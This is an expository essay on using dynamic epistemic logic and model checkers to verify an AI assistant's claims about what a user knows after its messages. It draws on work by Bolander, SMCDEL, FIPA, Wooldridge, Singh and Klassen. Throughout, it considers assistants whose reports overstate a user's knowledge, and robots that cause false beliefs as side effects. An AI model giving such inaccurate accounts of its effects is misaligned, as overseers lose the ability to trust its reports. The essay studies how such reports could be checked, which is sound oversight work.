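Bolander and Grosinger use both kinds of update in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*. Their *soft announcement* of F to a person makes all worlds where F is true more plausible to her than all worlds where it is false, and affects nobody else. Their *sensing* action lets her tell the two kinds of world apart.

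A trusted and true message gives Ana only belief, which may seem too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate notion, *defeasible knowledge*, which is belief that would survive any further true information. Ana knows r in this sense after the assistant's second message, because the actual world is now the most plausible one and true information never eliminates it.

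A true belief can fail this test. Suppose Ana believes that the report is lost because she thinks a fire destroyed the office disk. There was no fire, but someone deleted the file. If she hears that there was no fire, she will conclude that the report is safe, so true information would remove her true belief. Defeasible knowledge therefore excludes at least some of the lucky guesses that a checker should not count as knowledge, but still lets people learn from messages. It is probably closer to what an assistant means by "she knows".

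Plausibility models also show why some false messages do less lasting harm than others. If Ana takes "the backup worked" as a soft announcement, she believes it but still considers it possible that the backup failed, so a later alert can correct her. If she deletes that possibility instead, no true message can restore it.

Under the Success postulate of classical belief revision theory, a person who revises her beliefs by a sentence ends up believing it. The same holds for soft announcements of plain facts, so using them still means assuming Ana's trust.

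### Which false beliefs to correct

Bolander and Grosinger apply these models to a robot, Rob, who helps a human, Hanna. She has poured herself a coffee and sees a sugar dispenser, which contains salt. She also believes that the car parked behind her house is red, when it is blue. Rob knows about both mistakes. Correcting every false belief would make him a nuisance, so he needs a reason to mention one and not the other.

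The reason is that Hanna's plan depends on what the dispenser contains, while none of her plans depends on the colour of the car. Pouring from the dispenser makes the coffee sweet if it contains sugar but not if it contains salt, and a sip then leads to delight or disgust. Hanna believes that pouring and sipping will lead to delight, but Rob knows that they will lead to disgust. If he first makes a soft announcement that the dispenser contains salt, she correctly believes that her plan would end in disgust and can choose another.

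Hanna can't tell what is in the dispenser by pouring from it, but after a sip she knows that it was salt. A robot that checked only whether she would have a false belief *afterwards* would therefore find nothing to correct. For this reason, Bolander and Grosinger distinguish what Hanna will believe once she reaches a future situation from what she expects of it now. In their model of the moment after the sip, Hanna can tell the salt world from the sugar world, but the sugar world is still ranked as the one she had expected.

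A person's beliefs about the present don't always determine what she expects an action to bring about. Suppose Hanna tosses a coin inside a dice cup and thinks the coin is biased towards heads. She expects heads, but "Hanna believes that the toss will result in heads" is false in the standard notation, because the formula requires heads after every possible outcome and the toss could also result in tails. Her belief about the bias is a belief about the action, which the formula ignores. The logic therefore includes a separate operator for expectation, for which a completeness theorem has been proved.

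Ana's belief that the copy is still on her laptop is like Hanna's belief about the sugar. If she plans to send that copy to a client at five o'clock, the assistant should tell her before then that it is gone, because at five she will open the laptop and find out. Her mistaken belief about which server ran the backup may never matter. An assistant that reports "Ana knows everything she needs to know" is making a claim about her plans as well as her beliefs, so a checker needs a model of both.

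Bolander and Grosinger prove that, given such a model, a program can decide whether a relevant announcement exists, and find one if it does, in time polynomial in the size of the updated model. Rob starts with the model, so he already knows what Hanna believes and which outcomes she would dislike. The soft announcement also assumes that she trusts him.

### "I followed up with Ana"

So far the assistant's report has identified one event, but "I followed up with Ana" could describe several. Ana may have read a message from the assistant saying that the backup failed. The assistant may instead have asked her when the report is due, or left a message she hasn't opened.

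We can represent such a description as the set D of events that fit the words, called *designated* events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *More on action models and the Logic of Epistemic Actions*, a claim about what holds after a set of events is the conjunction of the claims about each event, so [E,D]G is true if and only if [E,e]G is true for every e in D. The weaker formula ⟨E,D⟩G means that at least one event in D can happen and makes G true.

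Following up changes some facts. For example, "the assistant has written to Ana" may be false before the follow-up, but it is true afterwards. Product update as defined above does not change facts, but the same entry describes an extension in which an event can change them, as flipping a switch turns a light off. With that extension, the three events give the following results.

| What the assistant adds | She read "the backup failed" | She read "when is the report due?" | She hasn't opened the message |
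|---|---|---|---|
| "I have written to her" | true | true | true |
| "She has heard from me" | true | true | false |
| "She knows that the backup failed" | true | only if she already knew | only if she already knew |

The description by itself supports only the first addition, because only that one holds for every event. The other two hold for some events, so a checker should ask what the follow-up was rather than call them false. "She knows that the backup worked" holds for none of the events, so a checker can reject it without finding out what the assistant did.

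A description that fits no possible event needs a separate check. A conjunction with no members counts as true, so if D is empty, every claim of the form [E,D]G passes. The same happens if D has members but none of their preconditions hold. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) defines an action as *applicable* if, in every world that might be the actual one, at least one designated event can happen. Testing for this first prevents an impossible follow-up from being used to prove any claim.

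Bolander also points out that in dynamic epistemic logic, when the preconditions of two events both hold, only one of them occurs. If the assistant might have told Ana about the failure and asked about the deadline in the same message, that combination has to be a separate event.

It matters whose uncertainty D represents. Bolander's example is a father collecting a birthday present that is at one of two post offices. While planning, he can't tell whether trying the first one will succeed, so he has *plan-time* uncertainty and both outcomes are designated. Once he tries, he will see whether it succeeded, so he has no *run-time* uncertainty and no link joins the outcomes.

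After the follow-up, the assistant is in a similar position to the father after his attempt. It knows whether it told Ana about the backup or asked about the deadline, so none of its links joins those two events. Only its report is loose, and the checker can clear that up by asking a more specific question or looking at the sent message. Without a read receipt, however, the assistant can't tell whether Ana opened the message. If asked to be more specific about that, it can only guess, so the checker needs evidence from Ana's side.

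### The reader who wasn't paying attention

A precise description can still cover several events, because the result of "I told Ana that the backup failed" depends on how she read it. Let h stand for "Ana is paying attention". The message then splits into two designated events, and f is true in both. In the first, h is true and Ana takes the message in. In the second, h is false and she thinks nothing has happened, so her link leads to the event n, as Ben's did.

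By the axiom, the first event always makes her believe f. The condition for the second event reduces to (f ∧ ¬h) → B_u f, which, when f is true and h is false, holds only if she already believed f. So the message is certain to leave Ana believing that the backup failed if and only if she was paying attention or already believed it. A checker therefore also needs to find out whether either of these was true.

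A reader who knows that she has unread mail knows that she may have missed something, and she can go and look. The inattentive Ana wrongly believes that there was nothing to miss, so she has no reason to check her inbox.

Ana may also read only half of a message. Suppose the assistant writes, "The backup failed, and it was the only copy", and she stops at the comma. She learns f, that the backup failed, and thinks that this was the whole message. For her to believe r as well, she must already have believed f → r, which the second half was supposed to tell her. If we checked only the message as sent, the assistant's "so" would look justified.

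*Endogenizing Epistemic Actions* (Nalls and Bjorndahl, 2017) describes earlier work by Bolander and others on announcements of this kind, in which each possible world specifies whether each person is paying attention. These announcements can also be written as event models, so accounting for attention requires no new kind of logic, though it does require an estimate of h.

### Does everyone know the event model?

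Nalls and Bjorndahl have a more general objection to event models. An event model represents people's uncertainty about what happened, but everyone in the resulting situation behaves as if they knew the event model itself, so it is in effect common knowledge who can tell which events apart.

In their example, Anne and Bob wonder whether a company policy passed. Carl comes from the board meeting and announces the result in French, which Bob understands and Anne doesn't. The natural event model has two events, "it passed" and "it didn't pass", which Bob can tell apart and Anne can't. After the update, Bob knows the result and Anne doesn't, as intended. But Anne also knows that Bob knows the result, and Bob knows that she doesn't, even though neither was assumed to know anything about the other's French.

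One can repair this by adding worlds where Bob doesn't speak French and a third event, in which Carl speaks and Bob doesn't understand. This works if Anne knows no French. If she does, the third event is inadequate because it doesn't specify which result Carl announced. In the worlds where Bob can't understand, Anne would fail to learn the result even though she understood Carl. The modeller must therefore split the third event in two, one for each result. If Bob is also unsure whether Anne speaks French, the modeller must add still more events.

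The repaired event models can represent these situations, but Nalls and Bjorndahl object that the modeller has to work out who is uncertain about what and then write it into the events by hand. The Kripke model already includes whether Bob speaks French, and the event model has to repeat it. It is also odd to count Carl's one sentence as a different action depending on who understands it. For a checker, the practical danger is that a simple event model can "prove" that Anne knows what Bob knows merely because someone drew it with two events.

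Their solution is to let each world determine which actions an agent can tell apart. Carl again has only two possible actions, and Bob can distinguish them only in worlds where he speaks French. If Anne doesn't know whether Bob speaks French, she doesn't know whether he understood, and the model needs no extra event to represent this. The modeller can make Anne speak French by changing one line.

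The axiom for knowledge changes accordingly. Someone knows G after an action if and only if, when the action is possible, she knows beforehand that G would hold after each action that she can't tell from it *in the actual world*. To state this axiom, Nalls and Bjorndahl add basic formulas for "this person can't tell this action from that one". They prove the axioms complete for the language with these formulas but leave the question open for the language without them.

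This removes much of the work of modelling a group chat in which some people understand a technical message and others don't. But the approach assumes that people know which actions they can distinguish, and that they never rule out the action that really took place. Ben's belief that nothing happened breaks the second assumption, and so does an ordinary misreading. Suppose the assistant writes, "The backup finished with exit code 1", a programmer's way of reporting an error. Ana takes the 1 for a count and believes that one backup succeeded. To represent her misreading, a checker has to go back to one-way links like Ben's and must already suspect that she misread the message.

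## Checking by computer, and turning ordinary language into logic

A case with one message and three worlds can be worked out by hand, but one with ten facts, four people and a thread of replies is better handled by a program. A *model checker* takes three inputs: a Kripke model with one world marked as the actual one, an action (an announcement or an event model), and a claim about what someone knows or believes afterwards. It returns yes if the claim is true and no if it isn't.

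The program follows the steps of the hand calculation. It tests whether the action can happen in the actual world, updates the model, follows the person's links from the new actual world, and tests the claim in every world they lead to. For a nested claim such as "the assistant knows that Ana knows", it follows the assistant's links first, then Ana's links from each world it reaches. A yes applies only to the model the program received, unlike a proof of validity, which applies to every model.

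Programs are most useful for sequences of messages, where intuition tends to fail. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, use an example from Waterloo. Wellington writes to Blücher that he wants to attack at dawn. Once the message arrives, Blücher knows the plan, but Wellington doesn't know that he knows. Once Blücher's reply arrives, Wellington does know, but Blücher doesn't know that Wellington has received it. In the backup story, once the assistant reads Ana's "got it", it knows that she knows about the failure. But Ana doesn't know that the assistant has read her reply, so she may still expect a reminder.

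### Too many worlds

Every additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of worlds, so thirty independent facts give more than a billion. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a card game, in which every possible deal needs its own world.

SMCDEL, a model checker for dynamic epistemic logic, avoids listing the worlds. Its user supplies a description with three parts:

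- a vocabulary, which is the list of basic facts;
- a *state law*, a formula that every possible world must satisfy;
- for each person, the facts that she observes.

The worlds are all the combinations of true and false that satisfy the law. Ana can't tell two of them apart if they agree on every fact she observes. A public announcement just adds the announced formula to the law.

In the backup story, the vocabulary is f (the backup failed) and r (the report is lost), and Ana observes neither. The law is r → f, since the report is safe if the backup worked. The question to check is whether she knows r after the assistant announces f.

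1. The old law r → f allows three worlds: both facts true, only f true, and neither true.
2. Adding f gives (r → f) ∧ f, which simplifies to f.
3. Because Ana observes neither fact, she knows r if and only if r is true in every combination that satisfies the new law.
4. The combination "f true, r false" satisfies the law, so the answer is no.

That combination is the world with the copy on her laptop.

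If we add f → r to the law, the answer becomes yes. But the law holds in every world of the model, so everyone knows it, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Adding f → r therefore assumes that Ana already knew it, which is the point in dispute. The backup was in fact the only copy, so f → r is true in the actual world, but a truth Ana may not know should affect only which world we choose as the actual one.

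SMCDEL stores the law as a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart that tests one fact at a time and ends in "true" or "false". When several branches would continue in the same way, the diagram stores that continuation only once. A law that allows every combination needs no tests, so its diagram has one node even if it represents a billion worlds.

Lists of observed facts can represent knowledge but not false belief. For belief, the description instead includes a formula about pairs of worlds. Every fact has two copies, so f describes the world Ana is in and f′ describes a world she considers possible. The formula ¬f′ means that, whichever world she is in, she considers only worlds where the backup worked. SMCDEL handles private messages and changes of fact similarly, by adding facts that record which event took place and what was true before it.

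### How hard the check is

When the model lists its worlds one by one, checking a claim about knowledge or announcements takes polynomial time. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete with event models.

The obvious method, removing the events with the reduction axioms, can make the formula grow exponentially. Aucher and Schwarzentruber instead keep a list of the events so far and never build the updated model. To test what Ana believes, their program goes through the original worlds she considers possible and, for each, the events she might think occurred. It checks the preconditions, tests the claim, and discards that combination before trying the next. This saves memory but can take a very long time. The proof that no method avoids the difficulty altogether encodes puzzles of the form "for both values of p there is a value of q such that for both values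 of s …", which are known to be PSPACE-complete.

Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any model makes a formula true, is even harder than checking a formula against a given model. Aucher and Schwarzentruber show that it is NEXPTIME-complete when formulas can leave open which of several events took place, as "I followed up with Ana" does. Even verifying a proposed solution can then take exponential time.

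Behnke and colleagues prove that, with SMCDEL's compact descriptions, all these checks on a given model are PSPACE-complete, including those about knowledge with no messages. This doesn't make the compact form worse, because complexity is measured against the size of the input, and the compact input may be exponentially smaller than the list of worlds it replaces. They recommend writing a description directly in compact form, since building the full Kripke model first would use up the memory that the method is meant to save.

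They also describe a trade-off between time and memory. Suppose there are forty facts and the assistant announces "facts 1 and 21 are true, or facts 2 and 22 are true, …, or facts 20 and 40 are true". If the diagram tests the facts in numerical order, it needs at least 2²¹ nodes, about two million, because it must store the values of the first twenty facts before it reaches any of the facts they are paired with. An algorithm that tries the combinations one at a time needs little memory but may have to try all 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

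An alternative to decision diagrams represents a person's uncertainty as a short *mental program*, such as "set f to true or to false", which produces the worlds she considers possible. The more she observes, the shorter her program becomes, because it has fewer facts to vary, whereas the formula for the decision diagram becomes longer. Behnke and colleagues prove that some mental programs have no small equivalent diagram, and they conjecture that some diagrams have no small equivalent program. In earlier benchmarks, symbolic structures outperformed ordinary Kripke models. The 2025 comparison covers worst cases rather than run times, and benchmarks of all the methods are planned.

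### Does the system let its user know why?

An assistant might claim that Ana knows both that the report is lost and why. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) turn such claims into formulas that a program can check over all possible runs of a system.

Their logic, YLTL², combines time, knowledge and causes. A user knows G at some moment if G holds at that moment in every run in which she would have observed the same things so far. A *cause* is described by the smallest changes to earlier actions that would have prevented the effect. The central requirement, in simplified notation, is

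□(E → ∃X K_u(X caused E)).

At every moment (□), if the effect E has occurred, there is some X such that the user knows that X caused it. In the basic version, X may involve only her own actions, so she learns what she could have done differently. In other versions, X may involve other people's actions, or everyone's.

Their main example is an auction in which the price falls until someone bids. Bidder 2 bids at step two and wins, and Bidder 1 bids at step three. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at step one, or at step two if she had won the tie-break. If she sees only her own bids, the auctioneer and whether she has won, she can't rule out that Bidder 2 bid at step one, in which case bidding at step two would have been too late. Since the cause of her loss differs between runs that look the same to her, she doesn't know the cause.

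Publishing every bid solves the problem but reveals who bid when. A third design announces only that the first bid has arrived. Bidder 1 then learns which of her own bids would have been early enough, but not whether the winning bid came from Bidder 2 or Bidder 3. With only two bidders, this design doesn't hide who placed the winning bid, because a bid that isn't hers must be the other person's.

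| Auction design | She knows what she could have done | She knows how others' bids caused her loss | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids hidden | no | no | yes |
| Bids public | yes | yes | no |
| First bid signalled | yes | no | only with three or more bidders |

The program took about a second to check each explainability requirement with two bidders, and between 7 and 10.4 seconds with five. The privacy checks never took much more than a second. The systems were small, with at most several thousand states.

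X stands for a set of runs, and no program can check every formula that quantifies freely over such sets. But an effect has exactly one cause at a given moment in a given run, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for X. It only checks whether the cause is the same in all the runs that the user can't tell apart. To do so, it tests whether each run belongs either to all of these causes or to none, which requires quantifying only over single runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this works for a restricted class of formulas that includes all their requirements, and they run the checks with an existing tool, AutoHyper. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the system but exponentially with the size of the formula for E.

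They found the same tension between explanation and privacy in two simple games. In rock paper scissors, a player who sees only the result can work out the other player's move and which move would have beaten it. One variant adds a well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then can't tell whether she faced paper or the well. This keeps her opponent's move private, but she doesn't know whether scissors or paper would have won. In the other game, a group wins if all its coins match. Telling a player that hers was the only mismatch explains the loss to her, but also reveals everyone else's coin.

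*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes a hiring system in which rejected applicants may or may not see the recruiter's preferences after the decision. Applicants' chances of an offer are the same either way, so a test that looked only at outcomes would miss the difference in what they know.

Suppose Ana's backup stops either when the disk is full or when she closes her laptop too early. The message "the backup failed" fits both causes, so she doesn't learn whether leaving the laptop open would have helped. A checker could detect this from the design alone, before any backup fails. But if a design passed the check, that would show only that the information reached her screen, because users in these models observe every output as soon as it appears, remember it and draw every conclusion that follows from it.

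### Could any message have had this effect?

So far we have given the program an action and had it check the effect. We can also start from the effect the assistant describes and ask whether any message could produce it. If none could, the assistant's account is false, and we don't need to look at the log.

*A composable language for action models* (French, Hales and Tay, 2014) shows how to compute an action that produces a desired state of knowledge, given enough freedom in choosing the messages and provided that state is consistent with what people know now. In the paper's example, Ed, James and Tim are waiting to hear about a grant application, which has succeeded. The desired state is that Ed knows this, James knows only that Ed or Tim knows the outcome, and Tim knows only that if the application had failed, James would know.

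Three separate messages achieve all this. The first congratulates Ed. The second tells James that at least one applicant on each grant has heard the outcome. The third tells Tim that the first investigator on every unsuccessful grant has been notified. It would be suspicious if an assistant claimed to have achieved such a result with one email to all three.

Restricting the assistant to public announcements makes the general problem much harder. French and van Ditmarsch proved in 2008 that satisfiability is undecidable for the logic that can express "some true announcement would make G hold", so no program can decide for every formula in that logic whether it is satisfiable. *Belief Manipulation Through Propositional Announcements* (2017) starts from that result and concludes that searching for announcements is hopeless if people can have beliefs about each other's beliefs and the models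 are rich enough. The result matters less for a checker with one particular finite model, because an announcement can only delete worlds. A program can therefore try every set of worlds that an announcement could leave, although there may be very many.

The same paper makes the problem decidable by dropping beliefs about beliefs. Each listener has beliefs about plain facts. Each also has a goal, which is something she should come to believe, and one announcement must achieve all the goals. The goals may contradict each other. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben knows whether the backup failed. Ana believes that a failed backup means a lost report, and Ben believes that the report is safe whatever happened. The announcement "the backup failed" then makes Ana believe that the report is lost, while Ben still believes that it is safe. Some other combinations of goals are impossible. For example, suppose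 p is the only fact in the vocabulary, and Ana believes p while Ben believes ¬p. No announcement can make them swap beliefs.

The complexity result assumes that listeners change their minds by *Dalal's rule*. On hearing F, a listener moves to the situations where F is true that differ in the fewest facts from one she considered possible. For each listener, a program can guess the situations she will move to and how many facts will change. The announcement is then "one of these situations is the actual one". The program checks that no guessed situation would change fewer facts for a listener than the number guessed for her, and that all those that change exactly that number satisfy her goal. This puts the problem in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. The paper leaves open whether the problem is that hard.

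Dalal's rule can miss the inference that the assistant's "so" relies on. Suppose Ana believes that the backup worked and the report is safe, but would say, if asked, that a failed backup would mean a lost report. The assistant then tells her f, that the backup failed. The nearest situation in which f is true changes only that one fact, so by the rule she now believes that the backup failed and the report is still safe. Because the rule treats f and r (the report is lost) as independent, the program would find that the message cannot make her believe r, although a real Ana might infer it at once.

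Announcements in this framework may be false, so a program that searches for something to say to Ana may return a false message because it is the shortest one that works. A checker should accept only true messages. Even then, the existence of a suitable message doesn't show that the assistant sent it.

### From a sentence to a formula

All the methods above take formulas as input, but assistants write in ordinary language. A person or a program has to translate their sentences into formulas, and a model checker can't detect mistakes in that translation.

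The sentence "I told Ana that the backup failed, so she knows the report is lost" has several plausible translations:

| Translation | Result | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| [f!]K_u r | not valid | The message alone doesn't guarantee that she knows the report is lost. |
| [f!]K_u f | valid | She learns that the backup *failed*. |
| [(f ∧ r)!]K_u r | valid | She learns that the report is lost if the message also says so. |
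| [f!]K_u r, with f → r in the state law | true throughout the model | She learns that the report is lost if she already knew that a failed backup means a lost report. |

The translation in the top row is correct. The others are easy mistakes to make, and each leads to a positive result. For example, a translator may read the whole sentence as an account of what Ana heard and write [(f ∧ r)!]K_u r, which puts the lost report into the message. This formula is valid, as the reduction axioms showed for the message with both halves. The proof is correct, but it is about a message that the assistant never sent.

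One safeguard is to test the translation on a case whose answer is already known. In the world with the laptop copy, "the backup failed" should not make Ana know that the report is lost. The correct formula is false there, but [f!]K_u f is true, and (f ∧ r) can't be truthfully announced. The state law that contains f → r rules this world out. A checker who runs the test before trusting a positive result would therefore catch all three mistakes, but only if they have thought of the laptop copy.

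Vague verbs cause other mistakes. "Ana is up to date on the backup" could mean that she knows *that* it failed or that she knows *whether* it failed. Mulhern's course chapter *Epistemic Logic with SMCDEL* shows how to check "knows whether" with the program. If the backup had worked and Ana knew it, she would also know whether it had failed. Checking "knows whether" when the assistant meant "knows that" may therefore hide an error about whether the backup failed.

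People also misread formal models. In one of Mulhern's examples there are two facts, both agents observe the first, and someone announces that the second is true. Two worlds are then left, since the first fact may be true or false, and the agents know which because they observe it. The chapter wrongly says they know the first fact because only one world is left. The program's answers are correct, but anyone who relied on this explanation would expect agents who *couldn't* observe the first fact to know it too.

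Language models are the obvious choice for translating ordinary language into logic. ToM-LM, which Tang and Belle presented in 2024, uses an external symbolic program to answer questions about what people believe. Behnke and colleagues cite it as an example of how a checker such as SMCDEL can improve on a language model alone. The program handles the logic reliably, but the answer still depends on the language model's translation.

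A more recent system relies more on the language model. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RecToM, which answers questions about nested beliefs in short stories. The language model turns each sentence into facts, such as who is in which room, and determines what each character could observe. Fixed rules add and remove facts as the story goes on. A character who misses an event keeps their earlier belief. To find where Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks Jacob thinks an object is, the system first reconstructs the story as Elizabeth saw it. It then works out what Isabella saw within that version, and does the same for Jacob.

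With either GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.5, RecToM answered every question correctly on Hi-ToM, a set of such stories with beliefs nested up to four levels deep. So four levels of nesting need not be an obstacle once the story has been turned into facts. The score is weaker evidence that a system of this kind could check claims about Ana.

Hi-ToM dates from 2023, so the models may have seen its stories, or many like them, in training. A test that separated reasoning from memory would keep the form of the stories but change the rules, for instance by letting someone who has left the room watch through a window. RecToM also receives rules about who can observe what. On Hi-ToM, people in a room see what happens there, everyone notices arrivals and departures, and only the speaker and the listener hear a private remark. No such rule settles whether Ana took in an email in a crowded inbox, which is what the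 checker has to determine.

Lei and colleagues also make a *closed-world assumption*, which means that anything not recorded as true counts as false. This does no harm in a story about objects in boxes, because the story mentions every object that matters. But the assistant's records may never mention Ana's laptop. The system would then treat a second copy of the report as nonexistent, for her and for everyone else, and could not represent her as unsure whether one exists. Given the rule that a report with no remaining copy is lost, it would conclude that she believes the report is lost, and the assistant's sentence would pass.

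## Limits: unstated side effects and beliefs nobody can observe

Checking the claim "I told Ana that the backup failed" requires deciding what "told" means. In the 1990s, designers of software agents tried to settle such questions in advance. They defined each type of message by what the sender must believe and what the receiver should come to believe, so that programs from different companies could agree on what their messages meant.

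### "Inform" as a pair of beliefs

One such standard came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2000) set three conditions for a sender who informs a receiver of something:

- The sender believes that it is true.
- The sender intends the receiver to believe it too.
- The sender does not already think that the receiver has a view about it.

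The intended result, or *rational effect*, is that the receiver believes it. If the assistant (a) informs Ana (u) that the backup failed (f), the formal definition is:

Precondition: B_a f ∧ ¬B_a(B_u f ∨ B_u ¬f ∨ U_u f ∨ U_u ¬f)

Rational effect: B_u f

Here ∨ means "or", and U_u f means that Ana is unsure about f but thinks it more likely than not. The precondition doesn't include the intention because, by a general rule, an agent that intends to perform an act also intends its rational effect.

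The third condition makes the type of message depend on what the assistant thinks Ana believes. If it thinks she already suspects the backup failed, the email is a "confirm". If it thinks she believes the backup worked, the same email is a "disconfirm". If it thinks she already believes the backup failed, a reminder is none of these. A checker who has the email and the server's records still can't tell which type of message it was.

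FIPA allowed that a message might not have its rational effect. Whether the receiver believes the message depends on how far she trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. In FIPA's example, Harry asks Sally whether it is raining, but he can't assume that he will find out, because she may be busy. When the assistant says "so she knows", it treats an intended result as an actual one.

Even the conditions on the sender were hard to test. FIPA acknowledged that it had no way to show that a given program satisfies the formal definitions.

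### Knowledge as a state of the program

In 1998, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described the problem of conformance testing, which is to determine whether a program respects the defined meanings of a communication language whenever it uses that language. For "inform", this resembles ordinary program verification, since one has to show that the program sends f only when it believes f. But that requires a way to attribute beliefs to the program, and Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, pointed out that nobody knew how to do this for beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind.

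To address this, he replaced belief with a kind of knowledge that he could define from the program itself. A program's local state is the line it has reached and the current values of its variables. Situations with the same local state are linked, as in a Kripke model, so the program counts as knowing f if f is true in every situation that shares its current local state.

Suppose the assistant's program has a variable called "status", which is 1 if the backup failed and 0 otherwise. When status is 1, the program knows that the backup failed. But if a network fault can also set status to 1, the program can be in the same local state when the backup worked, so it doesn't know that the backup failed even when it did. Checking what the program knows therefore requires examining how status gets its value, which takes a description of the backup software as well as the assistant.

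Wooldridge's rule for "inform" is that the sender must know the content. He illustrated it with a short program that first sets a variable x to 5. One line would inform another agent that x is not 5, but the program skips that line whenever x is 5. The program then adds 1 to x until x is greater than 6, and informs the other agent that x is greater than 6. This message follows the rule because Wooldridge counts a program as knowing the values of its own variables. The program never sends the false message, so he could claim that the program conforms.

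Wooldridge included the effect on the recipient as a separate rule, under which the recipient of an "inform" eventually knows its content. But this rule describes an ideal outcome, and the recipient doesn't have to satisfy it. He also assumed that a sender stops and waits until the recipient has received the message. An assistant that worked this way would do nothing else until Ana collected her email.

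The method therefore tests only the sender, and the tester needs the code and an adequate description of its surroundings. Wooldridge excluded human speech acts and called his language a proof of concept. A language model is also a program with states, so his definition of knowledge applies to it in principle. But it is hard to see how anyone would derive a proof from billions of weights, and researchers who want to know what a model represents run experiments on its activations instead.

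### Messages as public commitments

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objected to defining messages by mental states at all, because communication is public and beliefs are private. Companies that build agents for an open market also may not reveal how those agents work. He proposed defining a message by what its sender becomes answerable for.

Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh gave each message three claims. When the assistant informs Ana that the backup failed, it commits itself to the following:

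- *Objective:* the backup failed.
- *Subjective:* the assistant believes that it failed.
- *Practical:* the assistant has reason to know, so that it would not send this message unless the backup had failed.

The assistant owes the first two commitments to Ana and the practical one to the group in which they communicate. An observer can record the commitments each message creates and check whether the agents honour them. The observer can test the objective commitment by looking at the backup server, without needing access to the assistant's code.

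The three definitions give different verdicts on the same message:

| What happened | FIPA | Wooldridge | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant guessed that the backup had failed, believed its guess and was right | Conforms | Does not conform | Breaks only the practical commitment |
| The assistant wrongly but sincerely believed that the backup had failed | Conforms | Does not conform | Keeps only the subjective commitment |
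| The assistant said that the backup had failed, knowing that it had worked | Does not conform | Does not conform | Breaks all three commitments |
| The message was true and well founded, but Ana misread it | Conforms | Conforms | Keeps all three commitments |

FIPA's definition separates honest mistakes from lies, but to apply it, a checker must find out what the assistant believed. Wooldridge's definition can be tested from the program's code, but it doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from lies. Singh's can in principle, but he conceded that in open systems an agent can't safely determine whether another is sincere. He did make it possible to check whether the message was true and, if there is an authority to appeal to, whether the sender was entitled to send it.

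In the last row, the assistant's conduct satisfies all three definitions although Ana has learned nothing. Singh deliberately separated the act of informing from its effect on the listener, and his definition of "inform" puts no commitment on Ana.

He also emphasised that some acts count as done whatever the participants believe. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid, and pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises a payment even if the customer didn't mean to. Similarly, an office could have a rule that an email to Ana's work address counts as informing her. "I have informed Ana" would then be true as soon as the assistant sent the email, even if she didn't know yet. A checker should find out whether the assistant means that it sent the email or that Ana knows.

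### Effects that nobody stated

Each of these definitions concerns the content of a message. But an assistant can also change what people know by moving a file, and its message may not mention this effect. If it writes "I moved the report to the archive", it makes no claim about Ana's knowledge, so there is no formula for a model checker to test. Ana may still believe the report is in its old folder.

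Klassen and colleagues sort such epistemic side effects by the state in which they leave people:

- *False belief.* An AI system can cause it by giving false information, by doing something that observers misinterpret, or by changing the world without their noticing.
- *Ignorance.* A robot may put things where nobody knows to look for them.
- *Harmful true belief.* Bob believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe if it were open. In fact it is open, and there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant tells him that it is open, so he goes there and catches the disease.

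Bob started with two false beliefs, and correcting one of them made him worse off. A checker who verified only the assistant's sentence would find nothing wrong. Giving someone a true belief can also do harm if it reveals a secret, such as a surprise party.

What counts as a side effect depends on the objective, and Klassen and colleagues don't formally define when an objective explicitly specifies an effect. They note that reward functions in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually depend only on the state of the environment and not on anyone's beliefs. Under such an objective, every change in what a person knows is a side effect, even one the person wanted.

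### Adding the human's prospects to the reward

Klassen and colleagues made a robot take account of these effects indirectly. In their setting, the robot acts first and a human acts afterwards. The robot sees everything, while the human sees only part of the environment. The robot gets its own reward r for each step, and at the end it also gets a share of what the human can now expect to achieve:

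- Before the last step: r′ = α₁ · r
- At the last step: r′ = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

V(h, s) is the total reward the human can expect from then on, where h is what she has observed so far and s is the state in which the robot leaves the environment. What she does depends on h, and what happens as a result depends on s. If the floor is wet and she has seen no warning, she will walk across it and slip. The robot doesn't know exactly how she will behave, so E averages over the possibilities it considers. γ discounts later rewards, and α₁ and α₂ set the weights of the robot's reward and the human's.

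This reward also encourages the robot to help, since the reward rises whenever the human's prospects improve. A designer who wants to discourage harm without rewarding help can cap the human's term at its value before the robot acted. The robot would then get no credit for telling her something useful that left her better off than she was at the start.

### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the uncapped reward in a simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot and the human each lose one point for every action they take. The human can't see into closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. A point of the human's reward counts about four times as much as one of the robot's own.

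The experiment compared three robots. The *considerate* robot used the reward described above. The *self-interested* robot considered only its own task. The third gave the human's prospects the same weight as the considerate robot did, but treated her as if she could see everything. The table shows how many points the human lost because of each robot's behaviour.

| Experiment | Considerate | Self-interested | Assumes she sees everything |
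|---|---|---|---|
| A. She needs the dishes and, if they are not where she expects, tries the other cupboard | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B. She needs the cooking utensils and searches in the same way | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C. She needs the dishes but looks in only one cupboard | 0 | Could not finish her task | 0 |
| D. The floor is wet, and a sign warns her | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E. A cupboard contains food that has expired | 0 | 8 | 8 |

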